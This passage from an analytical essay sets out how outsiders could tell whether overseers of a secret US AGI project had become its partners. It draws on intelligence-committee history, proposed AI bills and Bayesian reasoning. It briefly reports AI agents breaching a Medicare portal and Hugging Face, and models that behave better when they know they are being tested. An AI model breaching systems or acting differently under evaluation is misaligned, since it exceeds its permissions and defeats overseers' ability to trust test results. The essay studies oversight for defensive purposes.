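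The kind of shock matters as well. Revelations that an agency has broken the law turn committee members against it. An attack on the country can make them more supportive of the agency, even when it failed to prevent the attack, because they want it to stop the next one. After September 11, the committees conducted a serious joint inquiry but mostly supported the agencies for several years.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a partial exception to the theory because it worked hard for decades without needing a scandal. Its members enjoyed their mission and gained influence from it. Overseers can therefore put plenty of effort into routine work if they find it rewarding, but such work may not keep them very skeptical.

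### Do stronger institutions bring better results?

All of these cases are American. The political scientist Michael Colaresi has compared democracies to find out whether oversight helps or harms their foreign policy. In *A Boom with Review* (2012), he argues that governments gain more from oversight than they lose, because citizens have more reason to trust a government that is keeping a policy secret if they know someone will eventually examine it. Many officials assume that oversight does harm, because investigations reveal secrets.

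His measure of oversight covers three kinds of institution: freedom of information laws that apply to national security, the legislature's powers to investigate, and the freedom of the press. He then used a Bradley-Terry model, a method that people also use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. The model gives each side in a dispute a strength, and the chance that a side with strength *a* beats a side with strength *b* is

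*P* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A country with a strength of 3 would therefore beat a country with a strength of 1 in 75 percent of their disputes. Colaresi used the model to test whether democracies with stronger oversight institutions were stronger in this sense. Those democracies were more likely to win international disputes than democracies without effective oversight, and they inflicted more casualties on their enemies. In a 2014 article for Good Authority, he reported that the advantage appeared in crises against non-democracies. He also wrote that the United States led his ranking in 1975 but had fallen towards the middle by 2005, as other countries adopted newer institutions.

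The result is encouraging for supporters of oversight, but it has several weaknesses as evidence about whether overseers are independent. The main one is that the measure records which powers overseers have, not how they use them. The Senate committee was acquiescent in 2003 and began to investigate the CIA's interrogations in 2009, but its legal powers were much the same in both years, so a ranking based on laws could not have detected the change.

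In a review of Colaresi's book, Helga Hernes, who once headed Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, observes that oversight bodies mostly examine surveillance of a country's own citizens and seldom deal with foreign policy. If so, it is unclear how their work would help a country win a dispute abroad. Countries with strong oversight may also be more successful because of other advantages, such as competent officials or public trust.

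*Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) notes that Colaresi linked oversight to higher military spending, more public support for military action and more success in crises. But nobody had tested a central step in his theory, that democracies with strong oversight can keep more secrets in the short term. The paper tests this by looking at when democracies mobilized their forces privately.

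The political scientist Tobias Gibson praises Colaresi's book but notes that it omits inspectors general, whose powers in the United States grew during the years it covers, 1975 to 2005. In Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014), he also warns against Colaresi's proposal to add oversight bodies, because oversight takes considerable resources and each body may leave the work to the others.

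*Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald, 2023) places the United States very differently. It finds that many legislatures lack security clearances, subpoena power or enough staff to understand what their armed forces are doing, and that Congress is the exception. The two findings can both be true, because this paper covers the military while Colaresi covers national security in general, including the press and information laws. But a country's rank clearly depends heavily on what the researcher measures. Colaresi's outcomes are also a narrow test of good policy, because a country could win a dispute with the help of an illegal or cruel program and his measure would record only the victory.

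### The cases compared

In the table, "warning" means the indicator would have given outsiders at the time a good reason to doubt the overseers. "False comfort" means it would have wrongly reassured them. The last column gives the most likely explanation for the failure.

| Case | Hearings and other activity | Laws and budgets | Questions and reports | Members and staff | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
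| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–77 | False comfort: busy for decades | Warning: pressed for a bigger program | Warning: little dissent | Mixed: expert, but devoted to the program | Overseers helped to run what they oversaw |
| CIA subcommittees, 1947–74 | Warning: rarely met | Little to see: the budget was secret | Warning: a leading overseer preferred not to know | Warning: a few powerful chairmen for decades | Trust and neglect |
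| Iran-contra, 1984–86 | No warning | False comfort: a strict ban | No warning: the denials were private | False comfort: committed chairmen | Deception |
| Interrogation and surveillance, 2001–06 | Warning: fewer open hearings | Warning: late reports, no act for 2006 | Mixed: a serious joint inquiry, then support for the agencies | Little warning | Deference to the president and poor information |
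| Firings and political pressure, 2025–26 | Warning: little scrutiny | False comfort: annual bills moved forward | Mixed: a bipartisan review, but of old reforms | Warning: House leaders removed members | Probably deference to the president |

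## Signs that an AGI project's overseers had become its partners

The US government has not publicly acknowledged an AGI project of its own. Private companies build the leading American models, and people still argue about whether the state should take over those companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) takes the opposite view and points out that every major technological revolution has brought calls for political control.

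The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October sounds like an AGI project. But Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes it as a four-member team that will coordinate Washington's work on AI. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. In September he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).)

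None of this rules out a secret project. Roughly five years after the U-2 spy plane program began, the Speaker of the House still did not know about it. An AGI project would need huge data centers, which are hard to hide, but it could use ones that companies already run.

### Who in Congress would oversee a project

The committees overseeing an AGI project would depend on which agency ran it. The intelligence committees would probably oversee a CIA project, and the Armed Services Committees a military one. A Commerce Department project would fall to committees that do most of their work in public. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) notes that Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" in October. That makes the intelligence committees somewhat more likely to have a role. The executive branch might also brief only a few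 congressional leaders, as the Bush administration did at first with its surveillance program.

Several Democrats want a new committee for AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November, Senator Hickenlooper's office wrote to the party's leaders, asking them to consider a select committee alongside the existing ones, with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Senate Democrats are still debating how best to act in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

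Other proposals would combine both chambers. The Center for American Progress (2026) argues that a joint select committee is the best way to deal with the danger of AI systems that do AI research themselves. In a December post, Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator, also called for a joint committee, with "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry", citing what Congress did for nuclear energy in the 1940s. That precedent is worrying because the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had great power over its agency but little independence from the program. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is safer here because it is far more about how legislators behave when they share a mission with the people they oversee than about how the technology works.

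Hickenlooper and Slotkin are mainly concerned with private companies, so it is unclear whether either committee would see a classified government project. The intelligence and Armed Services Committees would have reason to resist sharing authority, as the Armed Services Committees did when Congress created the intelligence committees. Hickenlooper's letter also says the new committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. A committee with that purpose might be much tougher on a Republican president's project than on a Democrat's.

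### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Congress is also considering bills that would regulate AI companies. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill covers anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that a developer's duties would depend on its size and would include independent audits and incident reports.

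The July bill would give the government some control over the auditors. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, a government official would license them under conflict-of-interest rules. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who violated the suspension order could face a fine of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison. Fathom, which supports the bill, stresses that the government could revoke the license of an auditor whose work failed in practice.

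LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it, and two stronger proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main difference |
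|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Requires approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets binding standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

These bills would not by themselves let Congress inspect a secret government project. The FRONTIER Act's definition would probably exclude a federal agency that trained a model for its own use, though it might cover a contractor. But the bills could create a group of experienced testers outside the developers. A congressional committee could then ask some of them to obtain security clearances and check the government's project.

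### What would differ from intelligence work

Overseers of an AGI project would struggle to find experts with no ties to it. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, or used to. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) recounts how Congress lost its own technical advisers in 1995 under Speaker Newt Gingrich, and argues for their return. The federal center that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act would have GAO monitor whether the market could supply enough auditors, which suggests its drafters feared a shortage. Secrecy would reduce the supply further, since each expert would need a clearance.

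AI projects also change quickly. A spy satellite takes years to build, so a committee that reviews it annually can follow its progress. An AI developer may replace a model between annual audits, so an audit that was accurate in January could describe a model that nobody uses by December. Legislation is even slower. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August for new language on containing models and a committee vote in September. Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

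Much of the evidence about an AGI project's safety would come from tests that its own staff had designed and run. The CIA also controlled most of the evidence about its interrogations, but Senate staff could at least compare its claims with cables that officers had written for other purposes. A test of an AI model produces evidence only if someone runs it, so project staff could omit an awkward test without hiding anything. They could also choose a version that the model was likely to pass. Some models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Overseers would therefore need the raw results and the power to order their own tests.

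A race with a rival state would give overseers a strong reason to support the project. Reuters reports that Clayton's task as AI czar is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead. Overseers who thought China was only months behind might see every safety test as a dangerous delay. The intelligence committees felt similar pressure after September 11, but it eased over time, whereas a race could keep the pressure high until one side won. The executive branch would also supply most of the information about the rival's progress, so overseers would have to check its claims about the race as well as about safety.

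### Ten signs

"Partners" here means overseers who support the project and have stopped testing its claims. Nobody has studied the overseers of a secret AGI project, so the ten signs in the table are inferences from intelligence oversight. Writers on AI supply the facts about current bills, tests and incidents. Some share concerns reflected in the signs, such as who controls the testers, but they have not shown that any of the signs can detect capture. For each sign, the last column gives an innocent reason why good overseers might show it.

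| Sign | Independent overseers | Partners | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between an incident and notice | Set a deadline and penalize late notice | Accept late notice without consequences | The project discovered the incident late |
| Who chooses the testers | Choose some of the testers themselves | Rely on testers the project chose | Few qualified people have clearances |
| Who receives the test results | Get full results directly from the testers | Get summaries from the project's managers | Managers need the results first to fix a danger |
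| Requests and conditions | Refuse some requests and impose conditions that cause delay | Approve nearly everything | The project drops plans it expects them to refuse |
| Disputed findings | Publish findings the project rejects | Publish only what the project accepts | The details would help a rival |
| Dissents | Publish minority views about the project's risks | Stay unanimous through serious incidents | Members honestly agree |
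| Staff and financial ties | Disclose ties and limit them | Have many ties and disclose few | Most experts have worked for a developer |
| Employees' complaints | Hear employees without their managers | Send complaints back to the project | Security rules restrict who may hear them |
| Arguments about the race | Ask for proof of the rival's progress | Use the rival as a reason to skip tests | The rival really is close |
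| Source of their claims | Cite evidence of their own | Repeat the project's assurances | Their own evidence is secret |

### How soon overseers learn of an incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a Medicare data portal. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

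The length of the delay is better evidence about the company than about the government. To judge overseers, an outsider needs to know how they reacted. Although the harm was small, Australia's prime minister objected in public, and the government began planning tougher rules. A government that saw itself as OpenAI's partner could have used the small harm as a reason to say nothing.

Overseers should record when an incident happened, when the project discovered it, and when they themselves learned of it. A long gap between the first two dates means the project is bad at monitoring its own systems. A long gap between the second and third suggests managers were reluctant to report the incident, though they may have needed a few days to work out what had happened. The June and September dates do not show how much of the Medicare delay fell into each gap.

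Outsiders would not see when a secret project's incidents happened or when its overseers were told. But the overseers could publish the number of incidents each year, the median and longest delays in notice, and how often they had penalized the project for late notice, without describing any incident. The July FRONTIER Act would set strict deadlines for companies to report safety incidents, and a similar deadline for a government project would make late notice much harder to excuse.

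Overseers who had become the project's partners would be inclined to accept a report of no incidents as proof of safety. Such a report would need checking, because incidents may have happened without anyone telling the overseers. Testers who work separately from the project could help find out. If they found several problems in a month while the project reported none all year, the overseers would have good reason to distrust the project's count.

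### Who chooses the testers

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading AI developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Outside auditors may notice problems that a company's employees have missed or grown used to. But a developer that hires its own auditors can choose ones it expects to be lenient and replace them if they are not, and the auditors would know this without being told.

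Licensing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, auditors would risk losing their licenses if they did poor work. But they would also compete with one another, and if developers could choose among them, an auditor with a reputation for leniency might win more business. The government would have to catch bad audits often enough that the risk of losing a license outweighed that advantage.

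The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by placing government evaluators inside the companies, where they could test models before the developer used them, even internally. These evaluators would see more than an annual auditor, but they would also work among the developers every day, and regulators in that position can come to share an industry's views without anyone planning it. Moving evaluators to a different company every year or two might help, although they would lose some of their knowledge of the systems with each move.

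The overseers of a secret project could choose a small outside team to run a sample of the most important tests and leave the rest to the project's own testers. They could then publish how many tests the outside team ran, how many were unannounced, and how often its results differed from the project's. Independent overseers would want some unannounced tests because a project that knows the date and method can prepare its model to pass. If overseers go several years without ordering one, a shortage of cleared experts becomes a weaker excuse, since they could have trained some in that time.

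### Who receives the test results

The US testing center is an example of how testers' independence can become doubtful without any change in the law. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), it is part of the Commerce Department and evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities.

Two unnamed former government officials said in November that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A month earlier, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The same report said that the commerce secretary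 had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the center.

Critics fear that the White House might alter or soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the move argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Each explanation is plausible, and a better-connected center could do more useful work if it remained free to report bad news.

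Its publications would be a good test of that freedom, but the center had stopped publishing its research by August, when Congress began asking why, and has not resumed. This looks like suppression, but the center has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also acting director. A small office in that condition might publish little even without political pressure. If it gets a permanent director and more money and still publishes nothing, suppression will become the more likely explanation.

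The center is part of the executive branch, so its new reporting line does not show that Congress has become anyone's partner. The questions in August suggest it has not. But if the White House were also directing an AGI project, the officials responsible for the project's success would see the test results first and could decide what Congress saw. Independent overseers would insist on receiving the full results from testers at the same time as the project's managers do. In June the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to write the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Such a law could specify whom the testers report to, so that an informal request could not change it.

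### When an independent reviewer agrees

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, claimed that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. In October, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of this claim, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

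METR also judged the risk to be low for its own reason, relying mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. If a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, a more capable model may be dangerous even with the same safeguards. Overseers who had only repeated Anthropic's conclusion would have had no warning of this.

The review drew on better evidence than the public had seen. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. METR was also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

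A useful record of a review would include whether the reviewers gave their own reasons, named the gaps in the evidence, and considered whether the same methods could have produced a different answer. METR did all of these, but a researcher who recorded only whether reviewers agreed with the developer would count it as a partner. METR also described Anthropic's evidence as inadequate, which a company seeking a friendly endorsement would not want. One could still object that Anthropic got the conclusion it wanted and that some readers would see only that.

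METR could publish its criticism because Anthropic is a private company. Reviewers of a classified project would probably need permission, so the overseers would have to publish the criticism for them. They could do this without revealing secrets, for example by saying that reviewers considered the risk low but found the monitoring weak. METR's review appeared about three months after the date Anthropic's claim described, so overseers would also need to say whether the conclusion still held for the newest model.

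### Refusals, disputes and dissents

An AGI project would probably ask its overseers to support a series of steps, such as training a larger model, letting AI systems do more of the research, or giving a model access to other agencies' computers. A congressional committee could not forbid these steps on its own, because the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983. It could write limits into a law, or persuade Congress to withhold money until the project met certain conditions. For instance, Congress might fund a larger training run only after an outside team had repeated the main safety tests.

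A condition set by overseers is better evidence of their independence if it delays the project. Overseers in a race will be tempted to waive a condition just when it begins to matter, because the project would then visibly lose ground by meeting it. If overseers set many conditions but waived each one the project missed, that would be a sign of partnership, however impressive the number of conditions looked.

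If the overseers never refuse anything, the reason may be that the project withdraws or changes proposals it expects them to reject. To check, the overseers could ask the project to keep a list of these proposals, and publish the yearly total. Project managers might pad the list with plans they never meant to carry out, so an inspector general should check a few entries against records from that time.

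It is safer to reveal that overseers and a project disagree about a finding than to reveal the finding itself. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help a rival state steal or copy it, but a rival would gain little from learning that outside testers and the project disagreed about whether people could reliably shut the model down. Independent overseers would therefore at least publish the number of serious disputes and how each one ended. Overseers who had become partners would be more likely to keep a report in draft until the project accepted every sentence.

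Outsiders would learn most from dissents in which members of the president's own party wrote that the project had not proved its safety claims. Unanimous support would be natural in a quiet year, but after a serious incident at least some members would probably disagree about what had gone wrong. Continued unanimity would then be harder to explain without pressure on the members or closeness to the project.

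### Ties and complaints

Money could be a bigger problem for an AGI project's overseers than it has been for the intelligence committees. Few campaign donors care about intelligence, but AI companies have a lot to gain or lose from federal policy. Hashim and colleagues expect AI-related spending on the 2028 election to far exceed what the industry spent on the 2026 midterms. If the government built AGI through private contractors, they could donate to the campaigns of the members who oversaw them. Members and their staff might also own shares that would rise if the project succeeded.

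Some ties would be unavoidable. Many retirement funds hold shares in large technology companies, and a committee that refused to hire anyone from an AI developer might have nobody who could understand a test report. Independent overseers would disclose their ties, sell individual shares in the contractors, and keep staff from reviewing a recent employer's work. Researchers could then check whether members with ties asked gentler questions than those without. The comparison would be imperfect, because members who already admired a company may be more likely to buy its shares.

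A company's support for the people who test it is also an ambiguous sign. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the federal testing center more money and support. It may want credible tests that reassure customers, or it may expect that a center dependent on the industry's goodwill will be gentle. Either way, a committee that approved the extra money would be favoring OpenAI only if it also weakened the tests.

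Employees could provide evidence that outsiders lack, such as failed tests and ignored warnings. On a classified project they could not safely tell a reporter, so the overseers might be almost the only outsiders they could approach. Lawmakers can overlook the need for a reporting channel even when they regulate private companies. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

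Independent overseers would interview employees without their managers present and investigate complaints without revealing who had made them. They could publish how many complaints they received and how many led to an inquiry. A low number of complaints would be hard to interpret, since employees may have nothing to report or may not trust the overseers. An anonymous survey asking staff whether they would feel safe approaching them would help distinguish these explanations.

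### Claims about safety and the race

When overseers have to tell the public that a secret project is safe without saying how they know, they can still describe the kind of evidence they have. "Our own testers spent six weeks trying to make the model disobey" is more informative than "we are confident in the safeguards", and it reveals little about the project. If overseers keep repeating the project's phrases and never mention a source of their own, outsiders should suspect that they don't have one. Security rules could explain one vague statement, but they are unlikely to explain years of them.

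Claims about a rival deserve the same scrutiny. A member who says China is six months behind should be able to say whether the estimate came from the project, an intelligence agency or outside researchers, and whether anyone has challenged it. The project's managers have an interest in making the race look close, because a close race justifies more money and fewer delays. But they may be right, and overseers who ignored a real threat would also be failing the public.

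The most useful evidence would come from how overseers responded when the estimate of a rival's progress changed. Suppose overseers agreed to skip some safety tests because they believed a rival was close, then learned it was two years behind. Independent overseers would ask for the tests to be restored, while partners would probably find another reason to keep going at the same speed.

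## Weighing the signs together

Every sign that an AGI project's overseers had become its partners also has an innocent explanation, so no single sign would settle the question. Several weak signs can still make a strong case together if they are independent, but if they all have the same cause, an outsider may learn no more from three of them than from one.

### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how to combine evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. If the odds of capture are 3 to 1, capture is three times as probable as independence, which makes its probability 75 percent. A sign's likelihood ratio is how much more probable the sign is if the overseers are captured than if they are independent. An outsider starts with the odds she would have given before seeing any signs, called the prior odds, and multiplies them by each sign's likelihood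 ratio (*L*) to get the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outsider first thinks capture and independence equally likely, so her prior odds are 1 to 1. She then learns that the overseers accept late notice of incidents, rely on testers the project chose, and have never published a dissent. Each sign is twice as likely if the overseers are captured as if they are independent. Her conclusion depends on how the signs are related.

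| Relation between the three signs | Calculation | Posterior odds | Probability of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, given the overseers' true state | 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Partly overlapping | 1 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 | 3.75 to 1 | 79% |
| All from one cause | 1 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

In the top row, each sign adds its full weight, on the assumption that captured committees that accept late notice are no more likely to lack dissents than captured committees that don't, and that the same is true among independent committees.

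The bottom row assumes that a passive chairman always produces all three signs and that any other chairman produces none. A chairman is twice as likely to be passive if the committee is captured, so the first sign doubles the odds of capture. That sign also tells the outsider that the chairman is passive, which makes the other two signs certain whether or not the committee is captured. Their likelihood ratios are therefore 1, and they leave the odds unchanged.

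Real signs will usually fall between these extremes. For each new sign, the outsider should ask how much more likely it is under capture than without it, given the signs she has already counted. The signs probably overlap somewhat, since committees tend to follow their chairmen, as Johnson found. Loyalty to a president could also produce few hearings, mild questions and no critical reports all at once.

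Signs that depend on different people are more likely to be separate evidence. For example, an anonymous survey of the project's employees depends much less on the chairman than the committee's hearings and reports do. If all three signs disappear within months of a new chairman's arrival, they probably had one cause.

The outsider must also count the signs she looked for and did not find. Suppose she checked ten signs, each of which appears in 40 percent of captured committees and 20 percent of independent ones. A sign that is present doubles the odds, while one that is absent multiplies them by 60/80, or 0.75. If three signs are present, seven are absent and all ten are independent, the odds are 8 × 0.75⁷, or about 1.07 to 1. That is a probability of 52 percent, almost exactly where she started. An accuser who listed only the three signs that were present would have reported 89 percent.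 (An absent sign counts only if she would have seen it had it been there, which secrecy will often prevent.)

The conclusion also depends on the prior. Someone who starts with a 10 percent estimate of the chance of capture would reach only 47 percent after seeing three independent signs that each double the odds. Two people with different priors can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether the committee is captured.

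### Why the ratios are hard to estimate

To estimate a likelihood ratio properly, researchers would need to compare how often a sign appeared in committees they knew to be captured and in committees they knew to be independent. The two US intelligence committees have served in 25 Congresses since 1977, which gives at most 50 committee terms. Many members and staff served in consecutive terms, so these are far from 50 separate cases.

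Ratios calculated from small groups are unstable. If a sign appeared in six of ten captured committees and three of ten independent ones, its ratio would be 2. A change of one case in each group could lower the ratio to 1.25 or raise it to 3.5.

Nobody can reliably sort the committees into captured and independent either. A thoroughly captured committee will not investigate itself, and if nobody leaks, historians may never learn what it ignored, so researchers would probably classify it as independent. Signs of capture would then look more common among independent committees than they really are, and the estimated ratios would be too close to 1. Researchers could also wrongly classify a committee as captured because it showed the expected signs, which would make those signs look more reliable than they are.

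Known scandals are a biased sample for a related reason. The record of hearings gave outsiders a warning in three of the five cases compared earlier, all of them alleged failures. Even if all five had been cases of capture, which most probably were not, they would show only how often hearings give a warning when a committee is captured. The ratio also depends on how often hearings give a false warning about a good committee. If that rate were also three in five, the ratio would be 1 and the sign would be worthless. If it were one in ten, the ratio would be 6. Historians seldom study good committees, because an operation that officials dropped for fear of the committee causes no scandal.

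The comparison also leaves out neglectful committees. A captured committee might be several times as likely as a vigilant one to hold few hearings, but no more likely than a neglectful one.

Outsiders should therefore use a range for each ratio instead of a single number. If the three signs in the example are independent but each ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3, the probability of capture lies between 63 and 96 percent. A range that wide could justify an investigation, but not an announcement that the overseers were captured.

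### How scoring changes behavior

A likelihood ratio can also change once people start using it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments try to use them for control. If newspapers ranked committees by how many hearings they held, a captured committee could hold more, and a high count would no longer distinguish it from an independent one.

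Something similar may be happening in Britain with the written questions that members of Parliament send to ministers. According to the Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), members submitted an average of 296 questions per sitting day between 2010 and 2024, and 604 in the second half of 2025. Ten members submitted 22 percent of the questions in that half-year. The Hansard Society thinks websites may have put pressure on members to look active by publishing figures that let voters compare them. Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026) reports that Wendy Chamberlain, the Liberal Democrats' chief whip, had a similar concern about league tables in the media.

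The Hansard Society lists the published figures as only one of seven possible causes, and says none is easy to quantify. Another is AI, which lets members and their staff draft questions faster. Any indicator based on volume reveals less about the people doing an activity as that activity becomes easier.

Even without public rankings, legal minimums can limit overseers' freedom to choose their targets. Norway's EOS Committee, which oversees the country's intelligence and security services on behalf of parliament, had to carry out at least 23 inspections a year. It carried out 26 in 2016, according to its *Annual Report 2016* (2017). An evaluation panel appointed by parliament, Evalueringsutvalget (2016), recommended lowering the minimum for some services to give the overseers more choice. It found that the cases they opened on their own initiative did the most to uncover violations. But many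 of those cases began with something they had noticed during an inspection, so the panel wanted to keep a basic number of inspections.

Zegart writes that people most often evaluate oversight by hearings and legislation. These measures are among the easiest to inflate, because a chairman can schedule another briefing or introduce another bill without upsetting anyone at the agency.

A committee has more to lose when it publishes a finding that the agency rejects, because doing so uses up goodwill and the agency may prove it wrong in public. Overseers can also be blamed for a condition that delays an AGI project if a rival gets ahead. Captured overseers would be especially reluctant to accept these consequences, so disputed findings and conditions that delay a project should remain informative for longer after scoring begins.

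These signs can be gamed. A project and its friendly overseers could stage a quarrel over something trivial or agree on an easy condition. Scoring could also corrupt an independent committee by rewarding it for disputing sound findings. Scorers should therefore give credit for agreement that the overseers reached by checking the evidence themselves. It would also help to choose at random which months of a committee's records to examine, and to announce the choice only afterward.

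### Counts published by the committee

The easiest way to get better data would be for committees to publish more figures about their closed work. All House committees and most Senate committees must already report on their activities in each Congress, under a requirement that dates from 1970 (Brudnick 2023, *Guide to Committee Activity Reports*). The Senate Intelligence Committee has published these reports every two years since 1977.

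The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's latest report, *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024, when the committee held 102 interviews, meetings, briefings and hearings on the record. Only 25 were oversight hearings. Of those 25, 11 were about the budget and 10 were open to the public.

The main objection to such counts is that the committee decides what to count. The Lugar Center, which declines to grade the committee, recorded 94 hearings in 2021–22. Compared with that figure, the committee's 25 would be a fall of almost three-quarters, while the 102 would be a slight rise. Most of the difference probably comes from differing definitions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also lists closed meetings on its website by date and hour, but its titles are as vague as the House committee's.

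A complaint in the same report is more informative than the totals. The committee says that it "continues to be hampered" in overseeing cyber operations that intelligence agencies conduct jointly with the military's Cyber Command, and that it made the same complaint in previous reports. A captured committee would have little reason to keep complaining in public, but the problem has persisted, which suggests that the committee is weak on this subject.

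The counts of disputes and conditions suggested earlier would be better evidence of independence. The director of national intelligence already publishes some figures on classified work, in yearly statistics on the government's use of secret surveillance powers, as Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report* describes. But someone outside the committee would still have to check the committee's counts.

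### An auditor with a security clearance

An outside auditor could read a committee's secret records and publish a judgment without publishing the records. Norway has tried this. In March 2014 its parliament appointed an evaluation panel, Evalueringsutvalget, after the country's intelligence overseers, the EOS Committee, had asked for an outside review. The panel systematically examined 100 complaints the committee had handled and 100 cases the committee had opened on its own initiative. In February 2016 the panel reported that it had found no sign that the committee was too close to the services.

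That is better evidence than Norway had before, because an earlier review in 2000–01 relied largely on the overseers' evaluation of themselves. The panel also recorded complaints from some services that the overseers' annual reports were mostly criticism, a complaint they would be unlikely to make if they had captured the overseers. The panel's verdict was not entirely favorable, since it found that the overseers needed more expertise in technology and that some of their technical oversight involved receiving briefings more than investigating.

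The auditor could be captured too. One of the panel's six members was a former head of Norway's military intelligence service. Such a person knows where to look, but may also share the services' assumptions. The panel also had to apply to the ministry of justice or defense to see the most sensitive material, including details of sources and operations. An auditor of an AGI project's overseers would need to see how they had handled the most dangerous test results, which the project would most want to withhold.

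The arrangement would also be harder to copy in the United States. Norway had to pass a special law to give the panel access, even though members of its parliament cannot sit on the EOS Committee. American overseers are serving politicians, and many would strongly object to an outsider reading their private arguments. If party leaders chose the auditor, they could choose a lenient one. A panel would reduce that risk if each party chose some of its members and those members could publish dissents.

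### Transcripts released after a delay

A committee could also record its closed sessions and publish the transcripts years later, with the remaining secrets removed. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, releases transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings after about five years, and since 1993 the members have known that outsiders would eventually read what they said.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used computer analysis of language to study how the change affected discussion. Theory predicted that members would prepare better because outsiders would judge them, but would also conform more to avoid standing out. The researchers found evidence of both effects and concluded that the improvement in preparation was probably larger. They also summarized both results in the title of an article, *Greater transparency at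 the Fed has led to better informed though sterile internal debate*.

Conformity would do more harm among intelligence overseers, whose value depends on their willingness to dissent. They could also avoid the transcript more easily. The Fed's committee has to meet to set interest rates, but a senator can raise a doubt about a secret program in a phone call. The Senate Intelligence Committee already holds many briefings off the record, and more of its important conversations might move off the record too.

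A five-year delay in releasing transcripts could also be too long for an AGI project, which might finish its work before the public could read them. Members might still ask better questions from the first day if they knew that someone would eventually read the transcripts. A cleared auditor could read a random sample of new transcripts each year, without waiting for their release, and publish a judgment. Once the transcripts came out, historians could check whether the auditor had been too lenient.
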